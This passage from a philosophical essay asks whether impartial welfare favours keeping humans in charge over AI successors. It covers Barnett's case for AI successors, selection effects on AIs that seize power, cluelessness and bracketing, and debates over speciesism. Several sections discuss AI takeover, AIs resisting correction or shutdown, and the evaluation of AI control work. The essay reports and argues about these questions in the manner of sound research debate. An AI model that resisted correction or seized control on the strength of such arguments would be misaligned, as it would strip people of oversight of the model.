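He also doubts that humans would try very hard to increase total welfare. Few people are utilitarians, and birth rates are falling. When humans bring large numbers of other sentient beings into existence, they often do so to eat them. Barnett expects that if people controlled superhuman AI, they would spend most of the proceeds on themselves and their families. AIs that learned from human writing would pick up human moral concepts, and some might take impartial welfare more seriously than people do.

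The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already questioned the sympathy many people feel for such AIs. They picture the machines as humanity's children, but he considered an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit just as realistic. Barnett replied that even that company's AI workers might be conscious and satisfied. Other commenters worried that the workers might suffer, since fear and stress could be useful in workers that have to learn quickly. If so, a future that used such workers could be worse than an empty one, whether AIs or humans ran it.

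A commenter who works on AI safety argued, against Barnett, that most value would come from people or AIs who deliberately set out to create good lives, because a mind built for that purpose could hold far more welfare than one built to do a job. Suppose that resources spent this way produce 1,000 times as much welfare as resources spent on anything else. If humans devoted 1 per cent of their resources to it, that 1 per cent would account for 91 per cent of all the welfare in their civilisation. AIs that devoted 0.1 per cent would produce less than a fifth as much welfare as the humans, and AIs that devoted 2 per cent would produce nearly twice as much. In this example, the comparison depends mainly on how much each group devotes to creating good lives, and very little on how it uses the rest of its resources.

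Barnett answered that an AI might give itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons, and a utilitarian would count that pleasure in full. The commenter replied that selfish beings have no reason to create many more beings like themselves, and that ten billion people can enjoy only so much, however rich they are. Altruists would therefore have to create any much larger population.

Another AI safety researcher in the discussion offered a toy model of whether AIs would include as many altruists as humanity does. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. If each set gets equal influence, a thousandth of humanity's resources go to utilitarianism. If AIs draw their values at random from the same million, a millionth of their resources go to it on average. But this gap depends on the draw being random. If there were a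 one-in-ten chance that training on human writing had passed on humanity's thousand sets of values, the expected share would rise to about one in 10,000.

Barnett doubted that utilitarianism is a lucky accident, because creating good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at. The researcher thought that pleasure, pain and empathy help explain why some humans are utilitarians, and was less confident that AIs would have them. Barnett then asked whether the same worry applied to future generations, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. The worry does apply to some extent, but children inherit both a culture and a human nervous system from their parents, while AIs would inherit at most the culture.

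### If successor AIs would be better off than humans

Digital minds might also get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Bostrom and Shulman, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, connect this possibility with Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain much more from any sacrifice others make than those others lose.

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) compares a billion people with deeply fulfilling lives with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. Total welfare is higher in the AI world as long as each AI has more than a hundred-thousandth of a person's welfare. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians could therefore end up letting economic forces push humans aside, or even releasing rogue AIs on purpose. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a similar accusation against utilitarians at AI companies, claiming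 that they might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs.

But killing humans would do very little for impartial welfare. If humanity kept the Sun and its planets permanently, it would use only one of the roughly ten trillion stars in Bostrom's estimate, and digital minds could have the rest. A total utilitarian might object if humans kept the other stars empty, but that would be an objection to human control rather than to human survival. Humans could also build the happy digital minds themselves.

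Hendrycks would rather give up impartiality. He proposes that each agent add up everyone's wellbeing, *w*, after multiplying it by a connectedness score, *c*, which measures how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, relationships and values another being carries:

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*.

The theory becomes utilitarianism if *c* is 1 for everyone, and egoism if *c* is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else. In the version Hendrycks favours, beings who carry the same piece of the pattern divide the credit for it. Suppose a human community has an average wellbeing of 100, which gives it a score of 100. Suppose also that AIs with a wellbeing of 1 share only a generic 5 per cent of its pattern. Adding a hundred trillion of these AIs would lower the score to about 95, because they would take nearly all the credit for the shared 5 per cent. Replacing all the humans with them would lower it to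 0.05.

This formula rules out replacement, but only because the future is assessed from the community's point of view. It also gives a thousand identical happy minds no more weight than one, which few utilitarians would accept. Hendrycks offers a different standpoint and agrees with Barnett that impartial welfare is a poor basis for defending human rule.

### What a takeover reveals about an AI

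The AIs that matter here are the ones that would seize power, and they may be very different from the average AI. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson expects AIs of about human ability to live up to human moral standards better than most people do, because developers reward them for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness. But an AI that takes over has escaped or resisted its training in at least one important way.

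Selection of this kind can reverse the comparison. Suppose human values average 0 on some scale of goodness with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values average 1 but are much less predictable, with a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −1 would seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8, even though AIs as a whole have the better average.

Davidson then weakens this point. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects the law, and an AI could fail at both while still wanting broadly good things. Humans who seize power may also be cruel or vengeful in ways that AIs are not. Davidson still leans towards AI rule after allowing for selection, but he compares it with rule by one person or a small group, so we can infer little from his conclusion about a future in which billions of people share power.

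Davidson's optimism about AI values also depends on training methods that developers have been moving away from. He acknowledges that AIs increasingly learn by completing tasks in automated environments, which could give them a drive to make progress every minute or to waste no resources. A commenter added that AIs trained by trial and error have often learned goals their designers never intended. Experiments showing kind behaviour offer limited reassurance. Another commenter cited one in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated in about 65 per cent of prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 37 per cent for human players, but the model had nothing to win or lose.

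Together, these considerations suggest that AIs that seized control would probably produce less welfare than a broadly shared human civilisation, though they might still produce some.

### Does ignorance favour neither side?

Barnett would resist even that tentative judgement. He thinks an impartial utilitarian should suspend judgement because nobody has good evidence about the goals of future AIs, and he warns that acting on a 51 to 49 balance of evidence would mean changing course constantly. He concludes that the effects that are easier to predict, above all those on people now alive, favour faster development. Those effects could reasonably break a tie, but they are a poor reason to ignore a small expected difference in the long-term future, because by the standard of impartial welfare such a difference outweighs anything that happens to the eight billion people now alive.

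Ignorance can be a reason to wait. Suppose that a human-run future is worth 1 and that an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. A planner who has to choose today is indifferent between them. If she keeps humans in charge until researchers find out which value is correct, she can hand over to the AIs only if their future is worth 2, and the expected value rises to 1.5. Even if the research had a one-in-ten chance of success, and humans had a one-in-ten chance of acting on it, the expected value would be 1.005. If the future lasts a billion years, that gain of half a per cent is equivalent to 5 million years, far more than the few decades lost by waiting.

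Choosing the AIs first doesn't offer the same opportunity, because AIs that had seized control would be unlikely to give it back. Barnett objects that delay isn't neutral either, because people who stay in charge may entrench themselves and never hand over control, however good the evidence. In the example, if the AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2.4, it is worth 1.2 on average, and waiting is better only if there is at least a 29 per cent chance that humans both learn the truth and act on it. So Barnett's objection has force if AIs look better than humans to begin with, but if they look equal or worse, the chance of learning more still favours waiting.

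Several of Barnett's critics appeal to human reflection. One said that he cared about whatever he would endorse after long thought, and that he expected other thoughtful humans to reach values closer to his than an AI with arbitrary goals would. Barnett replied that this assumes human values are special. His reply works against someone who defines a good future as one that humans would approve of. But a critic can keep impartial welfare as the standard and argue that humans, because they feel pleasure and pain, are more likely than an AI with arbitrary goals to discover what makes a life go well.

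Even then, humans need not do all the reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions, provided they are aligned, coherent and well tested, and change their priorities in response to moral arguments. He thinks this would be much better than locking in current values. These conditions take time to meet, so someone who agrees with him may want a delay now to make a better handover later. An impartial utilitarian can therefore favour keeping humans in charge for the next few decades without wanting this to be permanent.

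Neither humans nor reflective AIs would necessarily remain in control. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could survive competition with "locust-like" values, which are directed only at growing and consuming resources. If they couldn't, the civilisation that filled the galaxy might contain little welfare, whether humans or AIs had started it.

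### What would settle the matter

Researchers would need a way to measure welfare in AIs, and finding that some AIs are conscious would be only a start. The measure would first have to work on humans and animals, for which there is independent evidence of pleasure and pain. Researchers would then have to use it to compare how much welfare different kinds of AI, including those that might seize control, get from the same computing power.

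They would also need to know what those AIs would want. One approach would be to deliberately train small systems to resist correction and see which of their other values survive. Reading an AI's goals reliably is already difficult, and a commenter on Barnett's 2025 essay expected it to become harder as AIs get better at planning and lying. Tools for reading those goals are among the main things alignment researchers hope to build during a delay.

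Barnett's case would also be stronger if governments and companies ignored good evidence of AI welfare, because people who did that would be unlikely to hand over control or to fill the galaxy with happy minds. If they instead accepted some sacrifice to pass laws protecting AIs that could suffer, an impartial utilitarian would have more reason to leave humans in charge while the research continued.

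## Can anyone tell which actions serve everyone in the long run?

An impartial planner could learn everything about the welfare of successor AIs and still not know what to do. Even if she were certain that a future run by humans would be better, she would have to work out whether a particular law or research project makes that future more likely. According to the astronomical waste argument, a ten-year delay is justified if it reduces the risk of catastrophe even slightly, but a delay that raises the risk does harm. The cluelessness objection is that nobody can tell which way such effects go. If an action's distant effects are much larger than its near ones, and nobody can foresee them, it may be impossible to judge by impartial welfare whether the action is good.

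### When unknown effects cancel

Hilary Greaves begins *Cluelessness* (2016) with a kind of ignorance she considers harmless. A man who helps an old woman across the road changes her timing by a few seconds, and she changes other people's. Eventually a couple conceives at a slightly different moment and has a different child, and everything that child and its descendants do is partly a result of the man's help. These effects grow over the generations, and the good ones don't exactly offset the bad. If an action had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of welfare, the total would on average be about 80 units above or below zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit to the old woman.

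But the man has no reason to expect the total to be bad rather than good. For any story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which ignoring her does. If he gives both stories the same probability, they cancel out in the expected value, and he can decide based on the benefit he can foresee.

The philosopher James Lenman objects to assigning equal probabilities merely because no evidence favours either side. As a general rule, this does lead to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could put the chance that it is red at one half (red or not red) or at one tenth (if she lists ten colours). Greaves replies that some restricted version of the rule must be right, because researchers rely on one whenever they draw conclusions from a medical trial. She thinks it clearly applies to the matching stories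 about the dictator.

### When reasons pull both ways

Greaves finds other cases more troubling. Saving children from malaria with bed nets also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

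AI policy has the same structure. Suppose a government is considering requiring a licence for large AI training runs. The requirement adds 10 units of welfare to the long-run future if it makes developers more careful, and removes 10 if it drives the work to countries with weaker oversight. The evidence is too limited to support one exact probability for the good result, but it rules out anything below 25 per cent or above 90 per cent. A planner in this position has imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The opposite policy, loosening the existing rules, has the reverse effects.

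| Probability that licences make developers more careful | Expected value of licences | Expected value of the opposite policy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5 | +5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +8 | −8 |

Licences are better at some of these probabilities and worse at others, so the evidence favours neither policy. The midpoint of the range is +1.5, but acting on it would mean adopting a probability of 57.5 per cent, which the evidence doesn't support over nearby ones.

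If the two policies were exactly tied, any small extra benefit would settle the choice. Here, a certain benefit of 1 unit for people now alive only moves the range for licences to between −4 and +9, so the planner still can't tell which policy is better. Impartial welfare alone is therefore not enough to support Barnett's view that predictable benefits to the living should decide when the long-run effects are unknown.

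Philosophers disagree about what the planner may do. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless an alternative is better on every probability in the set, so she may introduce licences or not. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any of them, so whatever she does is wrong. Greaves finds it more promising to say that there is no definite fact about which option is permissible, because this view best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable. She also allows that a sceptic may be right that a rational person simply settles on one probability and acts on it.

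### Effects nobody has thought of

Greaves's planner at least knows the competing arguments. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that people have never thought of many possible consequences of their actions, and picture other consequences too vaguely to say how good they would be. He calls this unawareness.

DiGiovanni argues that these unknown consequences may not cancel out as the stories about the dictator do. In DiGiovanni's example, a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy for AIs could help misaligned ones take over. This discovery should probably affect her view of whatever else she has missed, but it is unclear by how much. The ideas that occur to her also depend on her interests, her friends and what she reads, so they aren't a fair sample. A commenter replied that anyone who has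 evidence of a bias should correct for it. DiGiovanni answered that there is evidence of biases in several directions, so the overall correction is unclear.

He uses AI control, which aims to get useful work out of AIs safely even if they are misaligned, to illustrate the problem. He divides the future into four possibilities and makes what he calls "wild guesses" about how work on AI control would change the chance of each. In the following example, only the value of a future run by benevolent humans varies.

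| Future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs in control | −2 points | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +1 point | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 or +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.0058 or −0.0122 |

The work prevents the same number of takeovers in both versions, but does good in one and harm in the other. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, it is unclear whether the work prevents takeovers at all. AI control is slightly good if it lowers the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point, and harmful if it raises that chance by the same amount, perhaps because companies that use it grow complacent.

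These examples show that the answer can change within DiGiovanni's ranges, but not that the ranges are reasonable. With the figures in the table, AI control does good only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42. If the future under misaligned AIs were worth 0.1 instead of 0.7, that threshold would fall to 0.22, close to the bottom of his range of 0.2 to 2. Much of the doubt therefore comes from taking seriously that a takeover might turn out fairly well. DiGiovanni thinks picking narrower ranges would be arbitrary, but a critic can fairly ask him to defend the wide ones.

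DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, concludes that people have no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. He thinks honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on the total consequences still matter and can guide people's actions.

### Setting the unclear effects aside

A planner who wants to keep counting consequences could ignore the ones she is clueless about. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al. (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this idea into a decision rule called bracketing.

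Their main example compares a donation for malaria nets, worth 10 units to a child, with one that grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30 per cent after the wish donation, but between 30 and 80 per cent after the malaria donation, because of its effect on population. The wish donation has an expected value of 6, and the malaria donation anything from −60 to +15. Under bracketing, the donor sets future generations aside and compares 10 with 1, and so should buy the nets.

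One version of the rule drops every individual for whom the better option is unclear, which can lead to a choice that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Bob or Carl, while option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever man A would leave out. B always produces 20 units and A always 11. But a planner who has no idea which man each option would benefit drops both men and chooses A for Ann's sake. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so the planner chooses B.

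Even the better version can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. A person who followed such rankings one step at a time could keep trading until she ended up with something worse than she started with. The paper avoids this by having her rule out such sequences in advance, though the authors aren't sure they have found the best way to do it.

For AI, bracketing would usually mean setting aside effects on later generations and looking at effects on people alive now. A planner who set out to serve everyone would then act much like someone with a person-affecting view. Kollin and colleagues accept that bracketing generally favours work with near-term benefits. But it drops any effects that are unclear, including near-term ones.

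### Do narrower preferences escape the problem?

A strategist who cares only about her own people may not escape this problem. Greaves points out that even someone who cares only about his family can face it, because counting fewer people's wellbeing doesn't make it easier to foresee. A patriot who wants her country to flourish for a million years is about as clueless as a utilitarian about which actions would help. DiGiovanni likewise applies his conclusion to "any very far-reaching value system", whether or not it is impartial.

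Partial preferences help settle the choice if they give less weight to effects further in the future. Suppose again that licences bring a certain benefit of 1 unit to people now alive and a long-run effect worth between −5 and +8. Anyone who gives the long-run effect less than a fifth of the weight of the present benefit will favour licences on every probability in the set. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, this applies to effects more than about 160 years away.

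In practice, the benefit to people now alive isn't certain either. Licences could shift AI development to less careful developers within a few years, and their system could kill the strategist's own children. If the effect on people now alive could be anywhere between −1 and +2, even someone who ignores the far future has no clear answer about whether to support licences. DiGiovanni trusts people's judgement when they understand how their actions produce results and have succeeded in similar situations, but nobody has that experience with superintelligence.

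Still, a narrow standpoint removes much of the doubt about which outcomes are good. A mother who wants her children to live doesn't need to know whether successor AIs would flourish. If a takeover is the worst of DiGiovanni's four futures for her, then moving two percentage points of probability from it to the other three is an improvement, whatever values she gives those three. She does have to find out whether AI control makes a takeover less likely. That is hard, but it concerns the next few decades, and researchers can gather evidence on it.

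### Are best guesses good enough?

Many people who work on AI risk would tell the impartial planner to make her best guess and act on it. DiGiovanni collects several versions of this reply. Soares argues that people have to act in the end, and that doing nothing is also a bet. Carl Shulman holds that replacing precise probabilities with vague ones leads to worse predictions and decisions. Lewis adds that people forecast difficult geopolitical events better than chance, so their guesses about which actions do good should be informative too.

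DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for either option. He also thinks that success in forecasting near-term events is weak evidence that we can predict effects on the whole future. The second point seems right, but it applies less strongly to AI policy than to his most distant examples. Forecasters can improve by checking their predictions about whether a law drives developers abroad, though they will get no such feedback on how the law affects the galaxy in a million years.

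*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 essay, objects that DiGiovanni's argument leaves it unclear when people understand a decision well enough to trust their best guess. DiGiovanni's limit is the point where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Some questions about AI could fall on either side of that limit.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, another reply from 2026, recommends giving more weight to simple, robust arguments. DiGiovanni objects that this works only if the more complicated effects cancel out or are small, which he disputes. The organisers of a 2026 competition for critiques of his work wrote in their announcement that no definitive critique had yet appeared.

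### Is preventing extinction a safe bet?

Greaves and MacAskill think the case for reducing AI risk holds even when the probabilities are imprecise. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes an estimate as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on the problem. Some longtermists add that the consequences of extinction are unusually easy to predict because it is permanent.

Kollin and colleagues reply that even if people know extinction is bad, they may not know which actions prevent it. They cite Simon Friederich's work on measures that could backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, research to prevent pandemics might help someone build a bioweapon, and publicity about catastrophic risks might give malicious people ideas. Waiting to learn more is also dangerous, since a pause by careful developers may let a reckless one catch up.

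It is somewhat uncertain whether extinction is bad from an impartial standpoint, because that depends on whether the future would contain more happiness than suffering. People now alive who want to go on living can ignore that question, so their reason for preventing extinction is more secure than the impartial one longtermists usually give.

Whichever standpoint a strategist takes, she has more reason to trust a measure if she can find out whether it is backfiring. Suppose a company can release a new model only after showing that it doesn't resist being switched off. The test might give false reassurance, but engineers can check by training a model to resist and seeing whether the test detects it. If a publicity campaign leads a rival to build the same system faster, that effect is much harder to detect or undo.

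## Is it arbitrary to prefer a human future or one's own people's future?

A mother who plans around her children's survival can ignore many of the questions that an impartial planner faces, but she may have no good answer when someone asks why her children should matter more than other beings. People who want humanity to stay in charge face the same question about their species. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* (2024), called the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial standpoint. He would give even misaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would give some to human children who don't share his exact values.

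Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Peter Singer and other utilitarians reject it, often comparing it to racism. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett suggests that an automatic bias towards humans explains why people make preserving the human species the chief goal of AI policy. Some people who want humans to stay in charge reply that they don't care about species as such, while others say that they do and that they need no excuse for it.

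### What moral anti-realism leaves open

A preference can be arbitrary in the sense that nothing outside the person who holds it justifies it. Moral anti-realists think this is true of all moral values. Realists think that some moral truths are "stance independent", meaning that a person who denies them is making an error. *Debate*, a defence of realism, contrasts such truths with taste in ice cream, since a person who doesn't find ice cream tasty isn't making an error.

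If moral anti-realism is true, a strategist who prefers a human future isn't mistaken about any moral fact, and nobody can fault her for lacking an outside justification. But an impartial utilitarian isn't mistaken about one either, so anti-realism gives partial preferences no advantage over impartial ones. When a critic accused Barnett, an anti-realist, of assuming a deep moral truth, he replied that he was only applying a standard ethical theory, and he agreed that utilitarianism is also arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view.

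Realism wouldn't settle the dispute either. A realist could believe that everyone's welfare matters equally, or that parents ought to put their own children first.

Anti-realists can still criticise a preference for resting on a factual mistake or conflicting with the person's other values. Suppose a man says he favours humans over AIs because only humans can suffer. If he learned that some AIs suffer, he would have to extend his concern to them or admit that he had some other reason. Barnett's charge works best as this kind of criticism, aimed at people who say they count all welfare impartially, and has little force against anyone who never claimed to do so. One commenter on Barnett's 2025 essay was happy to value human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and Barnett accepted that his own argument matters only to people who hold the utilitarian view.

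### Defending one's own side

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thinks there is something absurd about fighting for values only because they are one's own. He compares people who fear an AI takeover to a soldier who admits he would wave a different flag if he had been born elsewhere, and then goes to war for his own. The soldier has no argument that could persuade the enemy, so he can only shoot. He wishes he could give up the cause, because he sees nothing precious in it except that it is his.

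Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of AI that works like a human brain, accepts most of this description in *Response to nostalgebraist*. He rejects only the soldier's wish to give up the cause, because he can't see why anyone would want to abandon what they care about most. He says he would value causing pain if he had been born a sadistic sociopath, but he wasn't, so he opposes it. He wants sadists to fail, though he doesn't want to kill them, and he doesn't expect to argue them out of their aims. He recalls reading that attempts to teach sociopaths kindness only made them better at manipulating people.

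The example is persuasive because most readers will still oppose cruelty after admitting that their genes and upbringing explain their opposition. Knowing where a value came from need not weaken it. But opposing armies usually have more in common than Byrnes has with a sadist. If the soldiers on both sides mainly want to go home to their families, they could accept a compromise on the border, and killing each other would be a poor way to get what they want. A soldier can accept anti-realism and stay loyal to his country, but it doesn't follow that he should fight for it.

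Byrnes is also less attached to the human species than his talk of flags suggests. He doesn't want AIs to murder anyone, but he agrees that a posthuman future could be good if it were full of love, beauty and adventure. He objects to a future run by AIs that don't value friendship, compassion or connection for their own sake. He can't prove that such a future would be bad, though he thinks his ancestors back to the Pleistocene would agree with him. He also doesn't expect intelligence to produce these feelings automatically, since some very capable people lack them. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* similarly counts a future of strange minds having their own sort of fun as a win, even if humans could barely understand it, but predicts that AIs will leave the universe bleak.

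People who hold this view want humans to stay in charge because they predict that AIs would create less of what they value. They aren't speciesists, because they would judge kind AIs and cruel humans by the same standard, and evidence about AIs could change their minds. A commenter on Barnett's essay said that many people who care about the long-term future would be content with emulated humans, which are digital copies of human minds and have no human genes. Barnett answered that preferring these copies to other AIs still favours whatever descends from humans. That is true of someone who would prefer a miserable copy to a happy AI, but not of someone who prefers copies only because copies are more likely to be capable of friendship.

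*It's OK to be biased towards humans* defends the bias more directly. It begins with the dispute over AI art, in which companies say that image generators learn as human artists do and artists reply that the machines only copy. The essay rejects an assumption both sides share, that a machine that learned like a human would deserve the same treatment. If human worth depends on intelligence, then people faced with a cleverer machine must either let it replace them or deny that it is clever. Someone who simply puts human flourishing first avoids that choice. The essay acknowledges that this is a bias and defends it as a good one.

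But the same author would welcome peaceful, artful, friendly aliens, and thinks animals also have some of the qualities that make people worth caring about. The essay calls these "people-y qualities" and doesn't define them. If these qualities are what matters, an AI that had them would matter too, even though it wasn't human.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the human species in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thought that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view. Humans are important to humans, and he thought this needed no outside justification. He also rejected the comparison with racism. Racists seldom give race alone as their reason for treating people badly, and usually add false claims about intelligence or character. But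 "she is a human being" can be a complete reason for helping a stranger, without any such claim.

Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought that a person listening to their case should ask which side she was on. The same question applies to anyone who says that happy AIs should replace humanity. Williams's reason for siding with humans is that they are "one of us", which doesn't depend on how much welfare the AIs would have. However, he doesn't show how strong that reason is, or why "us" should mean the species, since a nationalist can also say "she is one of us" without any false beliefs about foreigners.

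### Whose lights?

Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a comment on Barnett's essay that AIs will probably care about different things from humans, so a universe under their control will be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whether "our lights" meant his own values, those of people now alive or those of the species, since these can conflict. He suggested rereading the usual arguments with "North American values" in place of "human values", to see whether they seemed to favour an arbitrary group.

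The substitution shows that "their values differ from ours" is a weak objection when the difference is small. A North American imagining a future run by Brazilians can expect people to go on making friends, raising children and playing music, which she couldn't expect of a future run by AIs that cared about none of these things. Habryka's argument therefore depends on how different the AIs would be and in what ways.

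Barnett coined the word "shumanity" for everyone now alive and used "humanity" for all humans who could ever exist. Within about a century, ageing will have killed nearly everyone alive today. Their individual values will be lost too, even if human values in a broader sense survive in later generations. Barnett thinks this is a great loss, but he doubts that being replaced by AIs would be much worse than being replaced by future humans.

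Habryka thought our descendants' values would be closer to ours than AIs' values would be, because shared genes and culture pass on values much more reliably than AI training is likely to. How long this advantage lasts depends on how fast human values drift. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 98 per cent of the previous one's values, while AIs start with only 30 per cent of ours but copy their goals perfectly from then on. Our descendants would remain closer to us than the AIs for about 60 generations, or 1,500 years. But if half of our values come from a human nervous system that every generation inherits, our descendants will always share at least that half and so remain closer to us than the AIs.

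Barnett replied that future AIs won't be arbitrary minds, because human data and training methods will shape them. But training that passes on human values imperfectly may not preserve any of them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, distinguishes an AI that fully shares human values but gives them a low weight from one that has learned only part of them. The first might look after people once it had satisfied its other goals. The second might care about something close to human happiness, such as cheerful messages, and find a way to get it without humans.

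Habryka also argued that people now alive have obligations to their descendants because they have benefited from contracts, inheritance and other arrangements that link one generation to the next. He thinks they have no right to trade away their successors' influence to AIs. He added that obligations to very distant generations are much weaker, so his argument supports concern for the next few centuries better than it supports securing human control of the galaxy for a billion years. People who create AIs with interests of their own may also acquire obligations to those AIs.

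### Caring about individuals but not the species

Barnett has partial preferences too. He cares especially about his family, his friends and many other people now alive, but is roughly utilitarian about those who don't yet exist. He is puzzled by attachment to the species as an abstract category, and compares it to the outlook of an ideological nationalist who puts the nation's survival above the welfare of everyone living in it.

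The comparison fits someone who would let billions of people die of old age to make the species very slightly safer. It doesn't fit a woman who wants her daughter to live a long life and have children of her own, and who hopes humanity will continue as part of that wish.

Barnett uses a thought experiment to argue that most people care little about the human species. In one scenario, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone now alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right. But the first scenario also gives everyone now alive a far better life, so choosing it shows only that people care about other things besides the survival of the species.

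A cleaner test would give people now alive the same hundred good years in both scenarios and change only who comes afterwards. Another commenter came close to this by mentioning the film *Children of Men*, in which no more children are born. Infertility needn't shorten anyone's life, yet most people would find it deeply depressing. The commenter thought many would sacrifice their own lives to save humanity's future. That may be an exaggeration, but the example suggests that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond their own safety.

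### Giving weight to other preferences

Someone who doubts that her own values are special might try to satisfy everyone's preferences equally. This theory, preference utilitarianism, seems to offer a way of being fair to everybody even if there are no moral truths. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, sees the attraction but thinks it goes wrong over possible people, paperclip maximisers and sadists. ("Clippy" is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips.)

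Possible people are a problem for a theory that adds up preferences equally, because anyone could change the result by creating more minds. A commenter on *It's OK to be biased towards humans* imagined someone simulating a trillion beings designed to suffer unless the government adopted a particular policy, and called it moral blackmail. A paperclip maximiser would have a claim on the world's resources that no number of paperclips could satisfy. The theory would also favour torturing a man if he lost 100,000 units of satisfaction and a million sadists each gained one from watching.

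Carlsmith concludes that other beings' preferences should have some weight, but not that they should decide everything. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, even for someone who doesn't share their goals. He would also treat them with respect and help them when he could do so easily. He thinks a powerful total utilitarian might treat others worse, since human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently and their atoms could be used for something better.

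Giving preferences some weight doesn't protect people who are badly outnumbered. If there were a hundred trillion AIs and each counted for one ten-thousandth of a person, together they would count for ten billion people, more than everyone now alive. Carlsmith therefore also relies on boundaries, which don't lapse just because the other side is larger. These are the liberal rules against killing people, taking their property or interfering in what is properly their own business.

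Carlsmith tests this approach on an imaginary group of people who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they fill their garages and gardens with boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would tolerate this as it tolerates stamp collecting. He then imagines that the group becomes the most powerful in the world through hard work and honest trade. Everyone else keeps their rights and more than enough to live on, but most of the resources in the galaxy will eventually become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but very different from an invasion and more like losing a race to settle empty land. People may use force against an invader that would be wrong to use against a competitor.

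He would extend this tolerance to AIs, provided they respected other people's boundaries and didn't torture anyone within their own. An AI that seizes power by killing people is an aggressor whatever it is made of, so resisting it isn't speciesist. It is harder to justify denying all influence to an AI that obeys the law and has unusual interests.

### If humans may come first, may a nation?

Any reason for giving AIs less influence may also apply to other people.

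| Reason for exclusion | Which AIs it excludes | Which people it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| They don't belong to our group | All of them | Foreigners, if the group is a nation; nearly everyone, if it is a family |
| Their values would make the future worse by our lights | Most AIs with different goals | Many foreigners and many fellow citizens |
| They have no welfare | Those that feel nothing | Nobody |
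| They use force to take what belongs to others | Those that try to seize power | Aggressors |

*It's OK to be biased towards humans* tries to separate its position from racism by saying that racism diminishes the dignity of other humans. This is a good answer for readers who already think that all humans count, but a nationalist can argue in the same way that prejudice is wrong only when it harms the dignity of fellow citizens.

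Excluding AIs because of their values has a similar problem, which Carlsmith finds in a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined programmers whose AI was powerful enough to impose their values on the future. He wanted the AI to carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection instead, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith asks why the programmers should include only humanity if they already share the world with intelligent AIs that matter morally. They could answer that the AIs' values would make the future worse, but that would also be true of many humans' values, and taken to its extreme, this reasoning would lead the programmers to include only themselves.

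Suppose a future run entirely on the programmers' values is worth 1 to them, one run by humanity as a whole is worth 0.9, and one run by AIs is worth 0.1. If they wanted only the best future by their own values, they would share power with nobody. Including all of humanity lowers the value by 0.1, which they may accept for the sake of fairness. Giving AIs a tenth of the influence would then lower it from 0.9 to 0.82, a smaller sacrifice than the first. They would need a further reason to refuse, such as evidence that the AIs have no welfare or would use their share to seize the rest. Giving AIs half the influence would lower the value to 0.5, which the programmers could reasonably consider too much to give up. So fairness can support giving AIs some influence without supporting an equal vote for every AI. Equal votes would also reward whoever made the most copies.

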